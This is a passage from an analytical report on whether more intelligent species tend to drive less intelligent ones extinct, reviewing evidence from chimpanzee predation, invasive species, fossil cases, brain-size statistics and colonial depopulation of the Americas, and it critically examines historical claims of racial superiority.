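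Red colobus can also recover quickly. *Primate population dynamics in Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* (Chapman, Angedakin and colleagues, 2023) describes two areas elsewhere in Kibale that people had cleared. After 24 years of regrowth, red colobus were only 5% less common there than in the adjacent old forest. Chimpanzees probably have little effect on the monkeys in those areas, so the lack of a recovery at Ngogo is hard to explain without the chimpanzees.

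There are hardly any counts from the decade after 1984, so the start of the decline is uncertain. Some of the increase in chimpanzee sightings may have come from the chimpanzees getting used to people. But researchers who know the Ngogo chimpanzees individually have confirmed that their numbers grew steadily from 1998 to 2022.

Teelen (2008), in *Influence of chimpanzee predation on the red colobus population at Ngogo*, followed red colobus monkeys for three years and modeled the population's future from its birth and death rates. The monkeys could not replace the animals they were losing to chimpanzees. Teelen wrote that chimpanzees, like people, hunt for the greatest benefit "without regard for the consequences for the prey population".

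At first it was unclear how far the decline extended, because the path runs through the centre of the chimpanzees' range and counts elsewhere suggested that red colobus might be doing better there. Watts and Amsler (2013), in *Chimpanzee-red colobus encounter rates show a red colobus population decline*, tested this by recording how often the chimpanzees came across red colobus between 1998 and 2012. Encounters were more common further from the centre, but over that period they became rarer even near the edges. The monkeys had therefore declined throughout the study area, though most severely in the middle.

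The red colobus have not recovered. Chapman and colleagues extended the counts to December 2021 and found few left near the path. The chimpanzees now hunt them mainly around the edges of their own territories and on their neighbours' land. Elsewhere in the park, red colobus are common and in places increasing. *Fifty+ years of primate research illustrates complex drivers of abundance* (2025) reports that the numbers of Kibale's common monkeys have been fairly stable over 52 years, and that the total has probably risen as forest has grown back. The IUCN Red List's *Piliocolobus tephrosceles* (2020) describes several populations of this red colobus species outside Kibale, in western Tanzania.

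Scientific American's *Ugandan Chimpanzees May Be Hunting Red Colobus Monkeys into Extinction* has a misleading title, because the species has not gone extinct or even disappeared from Ngogo. Ngogo meets three of the four requirements for a sound case: chimpanzees are more intelligent than red colobus by any usual measure, there is good evidence that they caused the decline, and outsiders can check the record. It doesn't meet the fourth, because the loss is far from complete.

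The chimpanzees might have wiped out the red colobus if the forest had been an island. They meet one of the two conditions for driving prey extinct, because they can live on fruit and other monkeys when red colobus become scarce. Chapman and colleagues suspect that the chimpanzees have begun to reduce the black-and-white colobus too. But the red colobus were not naive prey, and they had a large population outside the chimpanzees' territory. The size of the chimpanzee community also seems to have mattered more than its intelligence, since other chimpanzees in Kibale are presumably just as clever but have not been seen hunting so heavily.

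### Gorillas, sea otters and the shortness of the record

Chimpanzees also kill apes of another species. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two attacks in Loango National Park, Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018 the researchers had seen chimpanzees and gorillas meet nine times without violence, and twice the animals had fed in the same tree. In 2019, parties of 27 chimpanzees attacked a group of five gorillas and later a group of seven, and an infant gorilla died each time. The chimpanzees didn't eat the first infant, though a female ate most of the second, so hunger alone may not explain the attacks. The attacks show that two species can live side by side peacefully for years and then fight, and that the side with greater numbers can win against much larger opponents, but two deaths are not evidence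 of a decline in gorillas.

Killer whales may have done more damage to sea otters in the Aleutian Islands, where otter numbers collapsed in the 1990s. James Estes and colleagues calculated in 1998 that fewer than four killer whales eating nothing but otters could have caused the collapse. They saw few attacks, so the evidence is mostly the timing, the lack of signs of disease or starvation, and the survival of otters in a lagoon that killer whales could not enter. Sea otters still live elsewhere on the Pacific coast, so the collapse was at most regional.

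The lack of a complete case is weaker evidence than it may seem. There are about 17,500 living species of birds and mammals. At the natural rate given earlier, one extinction per species per million years, we would expect about nine to have died out in the past 500 years without human influence. Other animals would have been the main cause of only some of those extinctions, and only some of those animals would have been more intelligent than the species they wiped out. Someone would also have had to observe these losses at a time when people were causing far more extinctions. Even if more intelligent animals regularly wiped out less intelligent ones over millions of years, field biologists might never have seen it happen.

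Fossils cover much longer periods, and two cases from them appear regularly in popular accounts of superior mammals replacing inferior ones.

### Dingoes and the thylacine on the Australian mainland

The thylacines that bounty hunters killed in Tasmania were the last of a species that had once lived across Australia. It disappeared from the mainland about 3,200 years ago. The dingo, a dog that people brought by boat from Asia, is usually suspected as the cause. Dingoes have larger brains than thylacines of about the same weight, so this could be a case of a more intelligent predator replacing a less intelligent one.

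The dates are consistent with dingoes having caused the mainland extinctions, but they leave little time. Lauren White and colleagues (2018) estimated from newly dated fossils that both thylacines and Tasmanian devils disappeared from the mainland between 3,227 and 3,179 years ago. The oldest firmly dated dingo bones, from Madura Cave in the south, are between 3,348 and 3,081 years old (Jane Balme and colleagues, 2018). If these dates are taken literally, the dingo had less than 170 years to spread across a continent and eliminate two predators. But it may have arrived well before its oldest known bones, and some genetic estimates put its arrival thousands of years earlier.

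Dingoes could have killed breeding female thylacines, although critics used to object that they were too small. In 2012, Mike Letnic, Melanie Fillios and Mathew Crowther measured bones of both species from the same parts of the mainland and found that dingoes were about as large as male thylacines and considerably larger than females. The best evidence implicating dingoes in the mainland extinctions is that thylacines and devils survived in Tasmania, which serves as a rough control because rising seas had cut it off long before dingoes reached Australia.

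But Tasmania differed in other ways too. At about the time the thylacine disappeared from the mainland, the human population there was growing and people were developing better tools. Droughts linked to El Niño were also getting stronger on the mainland, while Tasmania stayed wetter. Thomas Prowse and colleagues (2014) simulated people, dingoes, thylacines, devils and their prey, and found that the growth in human activity was the most probable cause, perhaps combined with the changing climate. Their result depends on how strongly the species affected one another, which nobody can measure now. White and colleagues found genetic signs that thylacines in Tasmania had also declined at around this time. If that is right, something other than dingoes was harming them, and climate is the obvious candidate.

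Dingoes may well have contributed, but the case is much weaker than its fame suggests. The extinction was also local, since the species lasted another 3,000 years in Tasmania. People had introduced the dingoes, so even proof that dingoes caused the extinction would not give a case free of human influence.

### South America's lost predators

For most of the past 60 million years South America was an island continent. Its main mammal predators were the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials that ranged from the size of a weasel to the size of a bear. One of them, *Thylacosmilus*, had huge canine teeth like a sabre-toothed cat's. About three million years ago, on the usual dating, a land bridge formed at Panama, and cats, dogs and bears walked in from the north. The sparassodonts are now extinct, and cats and dogs live all over the continent.

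For much of the twentieth century, many palaeontologists took this as proof that placental mammals (those whose young develop for a long time in the womb, such as cats and people) were better competitors. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the invasion famous, and Harry Jerison, who developed the encephalisation quotient, thought that the northern mammals' larger brains gave them an advantage. If they were right, this would be the best nonhuman case, because the invaders arrived without human help and an entire group of predators disappeared.

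Better fossil dates have largely discredited the idea that northern predators drove the sparassodonts extinct. Francisco Prevosti, Analía Forasiepi and Natalia Zimicz (2013) compared the dates of the two groups and found that the sparassodonts had been declining for millions of years before the large northern predators appeared. The last known sparassodonts lived a little over three million years ago. The oldest fossils of dogs and weasels in South America are somewhat younger, and the large cats and bears came later still. *Thylacosmilus* seems to have been gone for more than a million years before sabre-toothed cats reached its part of the continent.

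Only relatives of the raccoon arrived early enough to meet the sparassodonts, about seven million years ago. Most of them ate plants as well as meat, so they were poor substitutes for a specialised predator. These raccoon relatives may still have competed with some of the smaller sparassodonts, and cats or dogs could have arrived earlier than their known fossils show, because the fossil record has long gaps. But on present evidence, cats arrived too late to have wiped out the sparassodonts. The cause of the extinction is still unclear, though changes in climate and in the sparassodonts' prey are both possible causes.

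### Rats, cats, a snake and a snail

Introduced species provide far more cases, and far better evidence, than either of these. In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Tim Doherty and colleagues used Red List assessments to link 30 kinds of introduced mammal predator to the extinction of 142 species: 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles. These account for 58% of modern extinctions in those three groups. Rodents, mostly rats, contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, with some counted under both.

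The count can't support a stronger claim than "had a part in", because the assessments rely largely on specialists' judgement, which Wallach and Lundgren objected to in Australia, and many of the victims had also lost habitat or been hunted. The evidence is much stronger in some individual cases. In the early 1960s ship rats reached Big South Cape Island, off the southern tip of New Zealand, which had been free of them. Muttonbirders, who visit the island each year to harvest young seabirds, reported in 1964 that the rats were everywhere, and wildlife officers hurried to move the native birds to other islands. They saved the South Island saddleback by moving 36 birds, but their attempts to save the bush wren and the South Island snipe failed. A large native bat also disappeared. The island was the last known refuge of the snipe and the bat, so rats almost certainly killed the last of both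 species.

Rats also learn quickly in laboratory mazes. If they were more intelligent than the snipe, then a more intelligent species did wipe out a less intelligent one, which Richards and colleagues said they had never come across. Their claim would then hold only if it excludes animals that people transported. Nobody tested the snipe, so the comparison can't be settled. Relative brain size doesn't help much either. On the encephalisation quotient, a cat scores about 1 and a rat about 0.4, so the introduced mammals linked to the most extinctions are average or below average. Chimpanzees score well above 2 and have not been shown to have wiped out any species.

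On Guam, a snake wiped out birds that were more intelligent than it was. The brown tree snake reached the island as a stowaway, probably in military cargo, and by the 1980s ten of Guam's twelve native forest birds had disappeared or were about to. The biologist Julie Savidge published the evidence against the snake in 1987, and it is among the strongest for any introduced predator. The birds had vanished from south to north, in the same order as the snake spread. She found no disease or pesticide that could explain the pattern, and snakes quickly took quail that she put out as bait where wild birds had gone.

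One of the victims, the Guam flycatcher, lived nowhere else and is extinct. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived only because zoos took in the last birds. The Mariana crow also died out on Guam but survives on the neighbouring island of Rota. Crows are among the most intelligent birds, and tree snakes aren't thought to be good at solving new problems. But the snake could climb to the nests at night, and it met both conditions for driving prey extinct.

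The rosy wolfsnail is a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States. From the 1950s, governments released it on Pacific islands to control the giant African snail, an introduced pest. It ate the native tree snails instead. Officials released it on Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977, and within about ten years all seven of the island's *Partula* tree snail species seemed to have disappeared from the wild. Trevor Coote and Éric Loève (2003) reported that only five of the 61 native tree snail species of the Society Islands, which include Moorea and Tahiti, were left in the wild. Zoos had rescued some of the others and have since returned several to the islands.

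Biologists had studied the Moorea snails for decades before the wolfsnail's release and could follow its advance valley by valley, so there is little doubt that it caused their decline. The evidence is less direct for islands that were not surveyed so closely. The wolfsnail is one of the most destructive predators on record by number of species wiped out, but it hunts by following slime trails, and no measure shows that it is more intelligent than the snails it eats.

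### A fungus and the first forests

Some of the deadliest organisms have no brain. The chytrid fungus infects the skin through which frogs and other amphibians take in water and salts, and a heavy infection can stop the heart. It probably came from East Asia and spread with the trade in live amphibians. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Science* that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species. They presumed 90 of these extinct, and estimated that another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

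Max Lambert and colleagues replied in 2020 that the data and methods did not support those totals. For many of the species, nobody had looked for the fungus while the animals were disappearing, so the link depended on timing, what had happened to similar species and expert opinion. Scheele and colleagues answered that investigators have to combine such clues when a disease has already passed through, and that waiting for direct proof would mean ignoring most of the losses. The exact figure of 90 extinctions is probably less certain than it sounds, because some amphibians presumed extinct have been found again.

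The critics didn't deny that the fungus can destroy whole communities of frogs. In Panama, Karen Lips and colleagues had watched it advance through the mountains and were already monitoring the amphibians at El Copé when it arrived in 2004. Dead frogs appeared within months, and about 30 species disappeared from the site. Because the team had predicted the fungus's arrival and counted the amphibians before and after, El Copé is much stronger evidence than any global total. Many of the lost species survive elsewhere, however, so most of these were local extinctions.

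The fungus infects hundreds of species, and some of them carry it without becoming very ill. Those animals keep it going while rarer and more vulnerable frogs die out, much as lizards kept the tree snake fed on Guam.

Richards and colleagues could have used any of these cases to show that less intelligent organisms can wipe out more intelligent ones, but they chose a much more doubtful example, plants in the Late Devonian. The argument is that the first forests, with deeper roots than earlier plants, broke up rock and released nutrients that washed into the sea. Algae multiplied, died and rotted, which used up the oxygen in the water. The forests also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which would have cooled the climate. Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler set out this explanation in detail in the 1990s, and layers of dark, oxygen-poor mud from the period fit it.

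Large volcanic eruptions are a rival explanation for the losses, which came in several waves over millions of years. The waves may have had different causes. Even if plants were responsible, this was the combined effect of many plant species on the whole planet, not one species eliminating another. Many of the victims, such as corals and reef-building sponges, had no brain to compare, though armoured fish died out too. The snake on Guam is a better example.

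### Chimpanzee groups that destroyed their neighbours

The chimpanzees of Ngogo have killed monkeys and other chimpanzees. In the attacks on other chimpanzees, both sides belong to the same species, so no general difference in intelligence can explain who won.

Jane Goodall's team recorded the best-known case at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. A chimpanzee community had split in two, and males of the larger group, Kasakela, began attacking members of the smaller one, Kahama. Within about four years all the Kahama males were dead or missing, and the group no longer existed. Kasakela took over its land but soon lost much of it to a stronger community from the south. Researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, and some critics argue that this caused the violence. In the Mahale Mountains, also in Tanzania, the males of one group had disappeared one by one by the early 1980s, and most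 of its females joined a larger neighbouring group. The larger group is only suspected of killing the males, because nobody saw most of them die.

The chimpanzees at Ngogo, which people have never fed, killed at least 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, according to Live Science's *A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors*. In 2009 they moved into land their rivals had used, increasing their territory by 22%. ASU News' *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025) reports that females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after, and that the risk of an infant dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. This is a before-and-after comparison of a single community, so good fruit years could explain part of the change. Still, it gives a plausible reason why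 killing neighbours might benefit chimpanzees.

The community's members had long formed loose clusters that mixed freely, but in 2015 the Western and Central clusters began to avoid each other. Several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before, and a new male had just taken the top rank. By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). Sandel, He and colleagues report in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) that one group then attacked the other 24 times over seven years and killed at least seven of its mature males and 17 of its infants.

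The attackers were the Western group, which had started out smaller. Kevin Lee, one of the researchers, describes it as the more cohesive of the two in ASU News' *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026). The males on both sides had grown up together, hunted together and patrolled the same borders, so they had the same skills and knew the same forest. By April 2026 the known death toll had reached 28, and the Western group had apparently lost nobody. It had overtaken the Central group in numbers and territory, though the Central group still existed.

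## Statistics across species: whether larger brains go with survival

Cases like Guam and Ngogo show what one predator did to its prey, but not whether intelligence usually makes a difference. To test that, biologists compare hundreds of species and look at which ones survived. If low intelligence made animals easier to wipe out, the species that died out should have had smaller brains than the survivors. Nearly all of these studies use brain size relative to body size, because few other measures exist for so many species.

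### The brains of the animals that died out

In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022), Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones. They estimated brain size from the volume of the skull cavity, and left out small islands because island life can change an animal's brain size and its risk of extinction.

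To compare animals of the same weight, Dembitzer and colleagues fitted a line of this form to the data:

log10(brain volume) = a + b × log10(body mass)

The slope b is the same for living and extinct species, but the intercept a is −0.93 for living species and −1.19 for extinct ones, so the line for living species is 0.26 higher at any given weight. A difference of 1 on this scale means ten times the volume, so 0.26 means 10^0.26, or about 1.8 times. More exactly, living species have brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same weight.

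The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for how closely the species are related. One way to do this is to adjust for each species' order, a large group such as the carnivores or the primates. A stricter way is to use the whole family tree.

| Allowance for relatedness | Intercept, living | Intercept, extinct | Living species' brains larger by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.93 | −1.19 | 83% |
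| Order | −0.77 | −0.96 | 53% |
| Family tree | −0.60 | −0.66 | 14% |

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose ten species have 100-gram brains and another ten, with the same body weight, have 200-gram brains. Nine species die out in the first group and one in the second. The survivors' brains then average 190 grams, 73% more than the victims' average of 110 grams, even though survivors and victims within each group had brains of the same size. Another difference between the groups, such as where they lived, could have caused the first group's greater losses.

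Something like this happened in the real data. The animals with the smallest brains for their weight were the extinct ground sloths, the glyptodonts (giant relatives of armadillos), the giant relatives of wombats and kangaroos, and a group of South American hoofed animals. The largest extinct sloth in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while its largest living relative, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kg. But these animals lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the losses were heaviest and the prey had never met a hominin. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that small brains made the losses there worse. They may be right, and if small brains caused a whole group to die out, comparing sloths only with other sloths would hide the effect. But the data can't separate the effect of a group's brain size from that of where it lived, so the 14% is the safer figure.

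A difference of 14% could still matter. Dembitzer and colleagues also predicted which species had died out, allowing for how the species were related. Body mass alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. The gain is small, but the model with brain size did much better on a standard score that penalises extra variables. Taken at face value, that model's slope implies that a brain 14% larger at the same body weight cuts the odds of extinction by nearly half. They found no difference between how fast the survivors' brains had been evolving and how fast those of the extinct species had, so the survivors had probably not evolved larger brains in response to the crisis.

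Part of the gap may come from fitting a straight line to brain and body size. *Humans are the exception* (Dolan, 2024) describes research showing that the relationship is curved, so the very largest mammals have smaller brains than a straight line predicts. The extinct species were generally heavier, weighing up to 11 tonnes, compared with 3.85 tonnes for the living ones. Extinct giants would then look small-brained just because of their size. Allowing for taxonomic order or the family tree probably removes some of this error, but not necessarily all.

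Dembitzer and colleagues contrast the American mastodon, which had a relatively small brain and died out, with the large-brained elephants that survive. But unlike the mastodon, those elephants lived alongside hominins in Africa and southern Asia. The woolly mammoth also died out, though its brain was about as large as a living elephant's.

### Living mammals: the cost of a large brain

*Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) compared the relative brain sizes of several hundred living mammal species with their Red List status and found that larger-brained species were more likely to be endangered, especially among small mammals. Abelson's explanation, reported in Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, is that brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, so a large-brained animal may suffer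 more when food is short, and that thinking can't solve some problems, such as polluted water. He had earlier presented an analysis that suggested the opposite, according to Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*. This reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on a simple correlation.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, investigated how brain size could raise extinction risk. They collected brain mass, body mass, length of pregnancy, age at weaning, litter size and population density for 474 living species. They drew 36 diagrams of which traits might affect which others and, through them, Red List status. If a diagram was correct, certain traits would be unrelated once others were held constant, so the team could test those predictions and reject the diagrams that failed.

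In the diagrams that best fit the data, a larger brain meant a longer pregnancy, later weaning and smaller litters. Longer pregnancy and later weaning in turn went with a higher risk of extinction. Once the team allowed for breeding speed and population density, brain size neither raised nor lowered that risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues criticise Abelson's analysis for leaving out these traits, which could have produced his correlation.

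The pattern also held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. No trait predicted the risk for another 40 species that faced habitat loss without hunting, but only 11 of those were threatened, which is too few to conclude much.

Primates were the exception, with larger brains also directly linked to higher extinction risk. This may be partly because most primates live in tropical forests that people are clearing. *The Current Status of the World's Primates* counted 319 of 491 primate species as threatened in 2020, including about 96% of those in Madagascar.

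Large-brained mammals also tend to live at lower population densities. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* compares the Barbary macaque with the siamang, a gibbon of the same average weight and diet. The macaque has a 95-gram brain and a density of about 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang has a 123-gram brain and a density of about 14. Among carnivores, *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* found that larger-brained species occupy smaller geographic ranges. A species with few animals in a small area is less likely to survive a bad decade.

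### Birds, and whether the results can be reconciled

Most studies of birds find that larger brains go with better survival. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared brain size with adult death rates in 220 species and found that death rates were lower in species with larger brains. But the study measured the survival of individual adults, and a species whose adults live long can still decline if it breeds slowly.

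Ducatez and colleagues (2020) studied innovative behaviour instead of brain size. They searched 204 ornithology journals and collected more than 3,800 reports of wild birds eating a new food or finding a new way to get it. In one, cormorants in New Zealand timed their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers left the fish confused. Such behaviour is closer to this report's definition of intelligence than a skull measurement is. Across 8,641 species, birds with at least one recorded innovation had a lower risk of extinction, and their populations were more likely to be stable or growing. Rare birds are less likely to be seen doing anything new, which alone could produce this result, but the link remained after the team adjusted for the number of papers published on each species.

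But Ducatez and colleagues found that innovation helped birds only against habitat destruction. They found no sign that it protected them against overexploitation by people or invasive species, the threats closest to one species wiping out another. The records cover only feeding, so they would miss a bird's skill at avoiding hunters or rats. Daniel Sol, one of the researchers, adds in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

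A larger brain seems to lower both how fast a population can breed and how many animals it loses, so whether it helps depends on the threat. This helps to reconcile these findings. Suppose an ordinary species can grow by 4% a year and loses 5% to a new threat, so it shrinks by 1%. A larger-brained relative can grow by only 3%. If its behaviour cuts the loss to 3%, its population holds steady. If cleverness hardly helps against the threat and the loss falls only to 4.5%, the relative shrinks by 1.5% a year and dies out first.

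This does not fully explain the Late Quaternary extinctions. Hunting was probably a major cause of them, so slow-breeding, large-brained species should have done badly, but Dembitzer and colleagues found that larger-brained species did better. Wariness may have worked better against people with spears than it does against guns and logging, but nobody has tested that. Alternatively, their result may reflect breeding speed or habitat more than brain size. They did not include those traits, and gestation cannot be observed in extinct species such as ground sloths.

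Abelson's own explanation is that people have changed what helps a species survive. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports his later finding that, over 40 million years, doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds of extinction for most carnivores but made little difference for the largest tenth. This fits badly with Dembitzer and colleagues' finding that larger brains helped mainly large animals, in a period when people were already spreading. The results are compatible if larger brains help against some threats and hurt against others, but no study has yet analysed extinct and living species together, along with their threats and breeding rates.

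### The argument from long-lived lineages

Klotz argues that if general intelligence were such a powerful advantage, clever lineages would outlast simple ones, and that they don't. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, have existed for about 3 billion years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and sharks for more than 400 million. Humans have existed for only about 300,000 years and have already developed nuclear weapons and other means of destroying themselves, which Klotz thinks no other way of living has produced.

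The comparison is between whole groups and a single species. "Horseshoe crabs" covers many species that replaced one another, and the fair counterpart would be primates, which go back more than 55 million years. At the natural extinction rate given earlier, a typical species lasts around a million years. *Homo sapiens* is young by that standard, so its survival so far is weak evidence either way.

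Klotz concedes that his argument also suffers from survivorship bias, because the simple lineages alive today are the ones that happened to last. He replies that some simple lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. But that would be likely even if intelligence helped. If 10,000 simple lineages lost half their number every 50 million years, about 20 would be left after 450 million years. If five intelligent lineages were twice as durable, losing half their number every 100 million years, the expected number left would be 0.2, so probably none would survive. An observer who looked only at the survivors would then see only simple lineages and could wrongly conclude that intelligence hurts survival. The real comparison favors simple lineages even more, since no animal with anything like general intelligence existed 450 million years ago.

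His second piece of evidence is mass extinctions. When an asteroid hit 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, or to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into habitats the dinosaurs had left. Klotz points out that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive. He treats this absence as significant, but a trait can be missing from such a list because nobody tested it. Christopher Torres and colleagues studied the brains of early birds and suggested in 2021 that an enlarged forebrain may have helped the ancestors of living birds survive, though their evidence comes from very few skulls.

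Klotz is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee a long future, and that simple organisms have done very well without it. He also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues on the disadvantages of large brains, but their finding concerns living mammals under present-day pressures and can't be extended to hundreds of millions of years. His argument is mainly about whether intelligence is good for the species that has it, and a species that lasts only a short time could still wipe out many others.

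### The brain of the newcomer

The studies above all measure the animals at risk, while research on introduced species examines the animals that arrive. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, examined more than 400 cases where people released mammals somewhere new. Species with larger relative brains were more likely to establish themselves, even after accounting for how much effort people had put into the introduction and how many habitats the species could use. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found the same for amphibians and reptiles in six of the seven regions, all except Australasia.

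Other animals don't fit this pattern. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes John Drake's study of 39 introduced fish, which found that success depended on how many young a species produced and how much parents invested in them. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that brain size had no effect on which parrot species became established after people released or lost them in the continental United States. Only the time since the first introduction mattered. Nearly all parrots have large brains for birds, so the study may have had little variation in brain size to test.

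Relative brain size may also be too crude a measure of intelligence. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found practically no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 introduced bird species. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found, in tests on 203 birds of 15 species, that larger-brained species were better at getting food out of puzzles, but not at learning new associations, reversing old ones or showing self-control. According to a release on Newswise, the California sea lion is remarkably intelligent but has a small brain for its size because its ancestors evolved larger bodies.

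Most introduced animals that establish a population are not known to have wiped out another species. Two that did enormous damage, the brown tree snake and the rosy wolfsnail, do not have notably large brains.

The claim that smarter species wipe out less intelligent ones concerns the gap in intelligence between the two, but most of these studies measure only one side. When people are always the destroyer, the victim's brain size gives some idea of the gap, but the gap varies very little from one victim to another. On the encephalisation quotient, people score about 7 and an average mammal scores 1. A victim with a brain 14% larger would score 1.14, which narrows the gap from 6 to 5.86, or by about 2%. Such data can't show what happens when the two species are nearly equal in intelligence, or when the destroyer isn't human.

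The East African carnivore study did use the brain sizes of the suspected killers, the hominins, but too many other things changed while hominin brains were growing to isolate the effect of brain size. A proper test would list encounters between species, including those that both survived, and record each side's intelligence and breeding rate and whether the prey had experience with similar predators. Islands with introduced predators would be a good place to start, because there are often records of when the predators arrived and which species were lost.

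## Human history: groups destroyed by other groups

Human history is full of encounters between sides nearly equal in ability, and brain-size statistics can't show what happens in such cases. Writers on AI cite conquests and genocides partly for that reason and partly because witnesses described many of them. But both sides belonged to one species, as in the killing between chimpanzee groups, and nobody has shown an innate difference in intelligence between the attackers and their victims.

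Most of these events happened before intelligence tests existed, and later scores can't show which group was more intelligent at the time. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, so a difference in scores between two groups is poor evidence of an inborn difference. Most human genetic variation, about 85% in Richard Lewontin's 1972 estimate, is between individuals of the same population. Societies differ enormously in their tools, crops, armies and written records, but children learn the skills behind these from the people around them, whoever their ancestors were.

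### Victory as proof of superiority

Nineteenth-century writers often assumed that the losers were inferior by nature. In 1864 Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, wrote that it led to the "inevitable extinction of all those low and mentally undeveloped populations" that Europeans met. Darwin predicted in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that within a few centuries the "civilised races" would almost certainly exterminate the "savage" ones. Writers of the time cited skull measurements and simple tools, but nobody had compared how well the two sides learned or solved problems. Much of the argument was circular, because it held that the losers were dying out from inferiority and then used their dying out as the main evidence that they were inferior.

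A colonist who believed this could blame the deaths on a law of nature rather than on any person. But in the second edition of his book, Darwin examined the Tasmanians' decline closely and attributed it to fighting, disease and a collapse in births after colonists had moved the survivors, whom he compared with wild animals that stop breeding in captivity. None of the causes he gave involves intelligence. Anyone who now cites colonial conquest as proof that the more intelligent side wins risks the same circular reasoning.

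### The Americas after 1492

The largest loss followed Columbus's arrival in the Americas. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) estimated that the population fell by 90%, from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. For the 1492 figure, they added up 119 published estimates for seven regions in every possible combination and took the median total. Half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

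They did not try to judge which estimates were better. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 2.2 to 52 million for central Mexico, and from 0.9 to 18 million for the United States and Canada. If most scholars have guessed too high, combining their estimates will give a number that is too high as well. The percentage lost is less sensitive to such an error. With 6 million survivors, a starting population of only 30 million would still mean a loss of 80%.

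Ancient DNA suggests that far fewer people lived in the Caribbean than the 3 million claimed by the sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas. According to the Florida Museum, *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) estimated 10,000 to 50,000 people for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. That may be too low, since Koch and colleagues cite a Spanish count of 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola alone in 1508, after years of deaths. For the mainland, *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* found that the effective population (roughly, the number of people who passed on their genes) fell by an average of 90% over the last 20 generations, ranging from 59% on South America's Pacific coast to over 99% in parts of Mexico. This measure doesn't depend on colonial records, though it doesn't count the whole population.

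Historians also disagree about the cause. Alfred Crosby argued in 1976 that smallpox and measles had spread through populations with no immunity and, according to a summary on the history website Bunk, killed 70% or more of Native people. Koch and colleagues also treat epidemics as the main cause. The Black Death, a single disease, killed 30–50% of Europeans, whereas at least eight major diseases struck the Americas. If each had killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% (0.7^8) would have survived.

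That calculation assumes the population did not recover between epidemics. Suppose instead that the eight epidemics came 12 years apart and the population grew by 2% a year in between, which is fast but slower than the settler population grew in colonial North America. Each epidemic and recovery would multiply the population by 0.7 × 1.02^12, or 0.89, leaving 39% after eight rounds. A loss of 90% would therefore require deadlier epidemics, or something that kept survivors from having and raising children. Forced labour, relocation, war and hunger could all have done that.

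*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) describes two camps in the debate over why Indigenous populations declined. Supporters of the "virgin soil" hypothesis blame a lack of resistance to new diseases, while supporters of the "Black Legend" hypothesis give more weight to killing, displacement, famine and falling births. Both camps question the witnesses' accounts, because colonial officials had reason to blame disease and early defenders of Indigenous people had reason to play it down. Collen and colleagues also point out that smallpox and measles still had a death rate of about 30% in Europe after many centuries of exposure, so Europeans can't have inherited very strong protection.

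The relative toll of disease and colonial violence varied from place to place. On Hispaniola, the Spaniards counted only about 26,000 Indigenous people in 1514, four years before the first recorded outbreak of smallpox. Forced labour in gold mines, hunger and violence, perhaps along with other infections, must have caused most of the early population loss there. In Mexico, one smallpox epidemic killed an estimated 30–50% of the population in 1520. In the Jemez area of New Mexico, archaeologists found that the population fell by 87%, but nearly a century after first contact, so contact alone was not enough to cause a collapse. Disease probably killed the most people overall, and colonial rule made the epidemics deadlier and recovery slower. Europeans were safer from smallpox mainly because many of them had survived it as children, not because of any difference in intelligence.

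### Tasmania

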